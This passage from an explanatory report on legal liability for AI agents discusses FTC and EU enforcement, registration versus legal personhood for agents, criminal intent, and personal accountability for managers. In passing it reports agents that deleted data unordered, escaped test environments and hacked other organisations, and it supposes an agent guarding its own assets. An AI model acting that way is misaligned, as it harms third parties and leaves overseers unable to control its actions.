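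That last claim doesn't fit the PocketOS deletion, which nobody had ordered. But Brinsa points out that the agent did not create its own access, so there are still people to question.

Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers before anyone writes new laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and within what limits. The article also cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. Ferguson's remarks show how the agency may approach these cases, but they are not binding law and do not mean that a developer is liable for every misuse of its product. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that possible misuse by others was not enough to make the company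 liable.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act. However, the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

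Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its public statements about safety and the safeguards on its models. The lawsuit and the Commission's planned investigations both concern developers' own conduct, so neither is likely to settle who pays when an ordinary company's agent makes a mistake.

### A responsible person or a legal person

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways the law could assign responsibility for agents' acts in future. Under the first, every agent that makes contracts would be registered to an identified person or organisation, which would be legally accountable for everything the agent did. Under the second, agents would become legal persons, as companies are. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, and a court could seize its assets to pay a judgment.

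The argument for the first model is that it makes someone who can prevent harm pay for it. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit the agent's authority and test new AI models. Registration would also help an injured outsider find out whom to sue.

Hadfield and Koh warn that this would go further than most existing law. Few legal systems make people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and a principal's liability for a human agent normally stops at the limits of actual or apparent authority. The difficulty grows as instructions become more general. A company that tells its agent to pay matched invoices has a fair idea of what the agent will do, but someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" does not. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses a team of agents instead of staff, without human oversight, and points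 out that it could be hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents do.

The second model appeals most to people who expect agents to become too numerous to trace. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a future in which billions of agents split and trade faster than anyone could follow. It proposes a corporate form for agents, the "A-corp", with its own legal rights and duties. The prospect of gains and losses would lead agents to organise themselves into units that the state could recognise, so the state would not have to work out which programs share a goal or look inside their models. The paper compares this to the invention of the corporation, which also shocked many lawyers.

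The strength of this proposal depends on whether agents would respond to gains and losses as the people who run a company do. Depending on its training and instructions, an agent might protect its assets if its goal required them.

Personhood could also shield the people who profit from an agent. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that those who gain from AI might avoid liability for the harm it causes. Suppose the invoice agent were a legal person with €50,000 and leaked bank details, costing suppliers €225,000. If only the agent were liable, the suppliers could recover at most 22% of their losses, and the company would keep everything it had saved by using an agent instead of clerks.

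Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring each agent to hold enough assets or insurance, or by making its owner pay whatever it could not. But making the owner pay depends, like the first model, on finding a responsible person. For the invoice agent, which works for one known company, personhood would add a defendant without solving any problem that the company's own liability leaves open. Personhood is easier to justify where nobody can discover whom an agent works for, although registration might prevent many such cases.

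### From the company to an individual

A company can be held liable without any individual in it being held liable. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt $812.02 without needing to ask who had written or approved the chatbot's answers. Employees can be personally liable for their own carelessness or fraud, but a claimant usually has more to gain by suing the employer. The problem of many hands can also mean that no individual's conduct was bad enough to support a claim.

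The gap is wider in criminal law, where many offences require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal. The agent cannot have criminal intent, and its user may not have had any either. The main US hacking law raises this problem because it refers to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending federal hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, but doubts it would be practical to hold the agent itself responsible.

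Company directors' duties fill part of the gap, because directors must take reasonable steps to stay informed about the company's affairs. Blycha and colleagues argue that these duties extend to agents that staff use without approval, so a director could be at fault for not knowing about them. However, directors generally owe these duties to the company rather than to outsiders, so an unpaid window cleaner could not normally rely on them.

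Financial regulation comes closer to identifying a responsible individual. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms, senior managers need a regulator's approval and have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine her personally, but it must show that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

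Regulators have already used the regime to fine a manager over a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourced IT work properly.

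If a bank's invoice agent began paying bills twice, the regulator could ask the responsible manager the same questions a finance director would ask the agent's owner, but it could not fine the manager merely because the agent made a mistake. The example company is not a financial firm, so its finance manager would normally have to answer these questions only to her employer.
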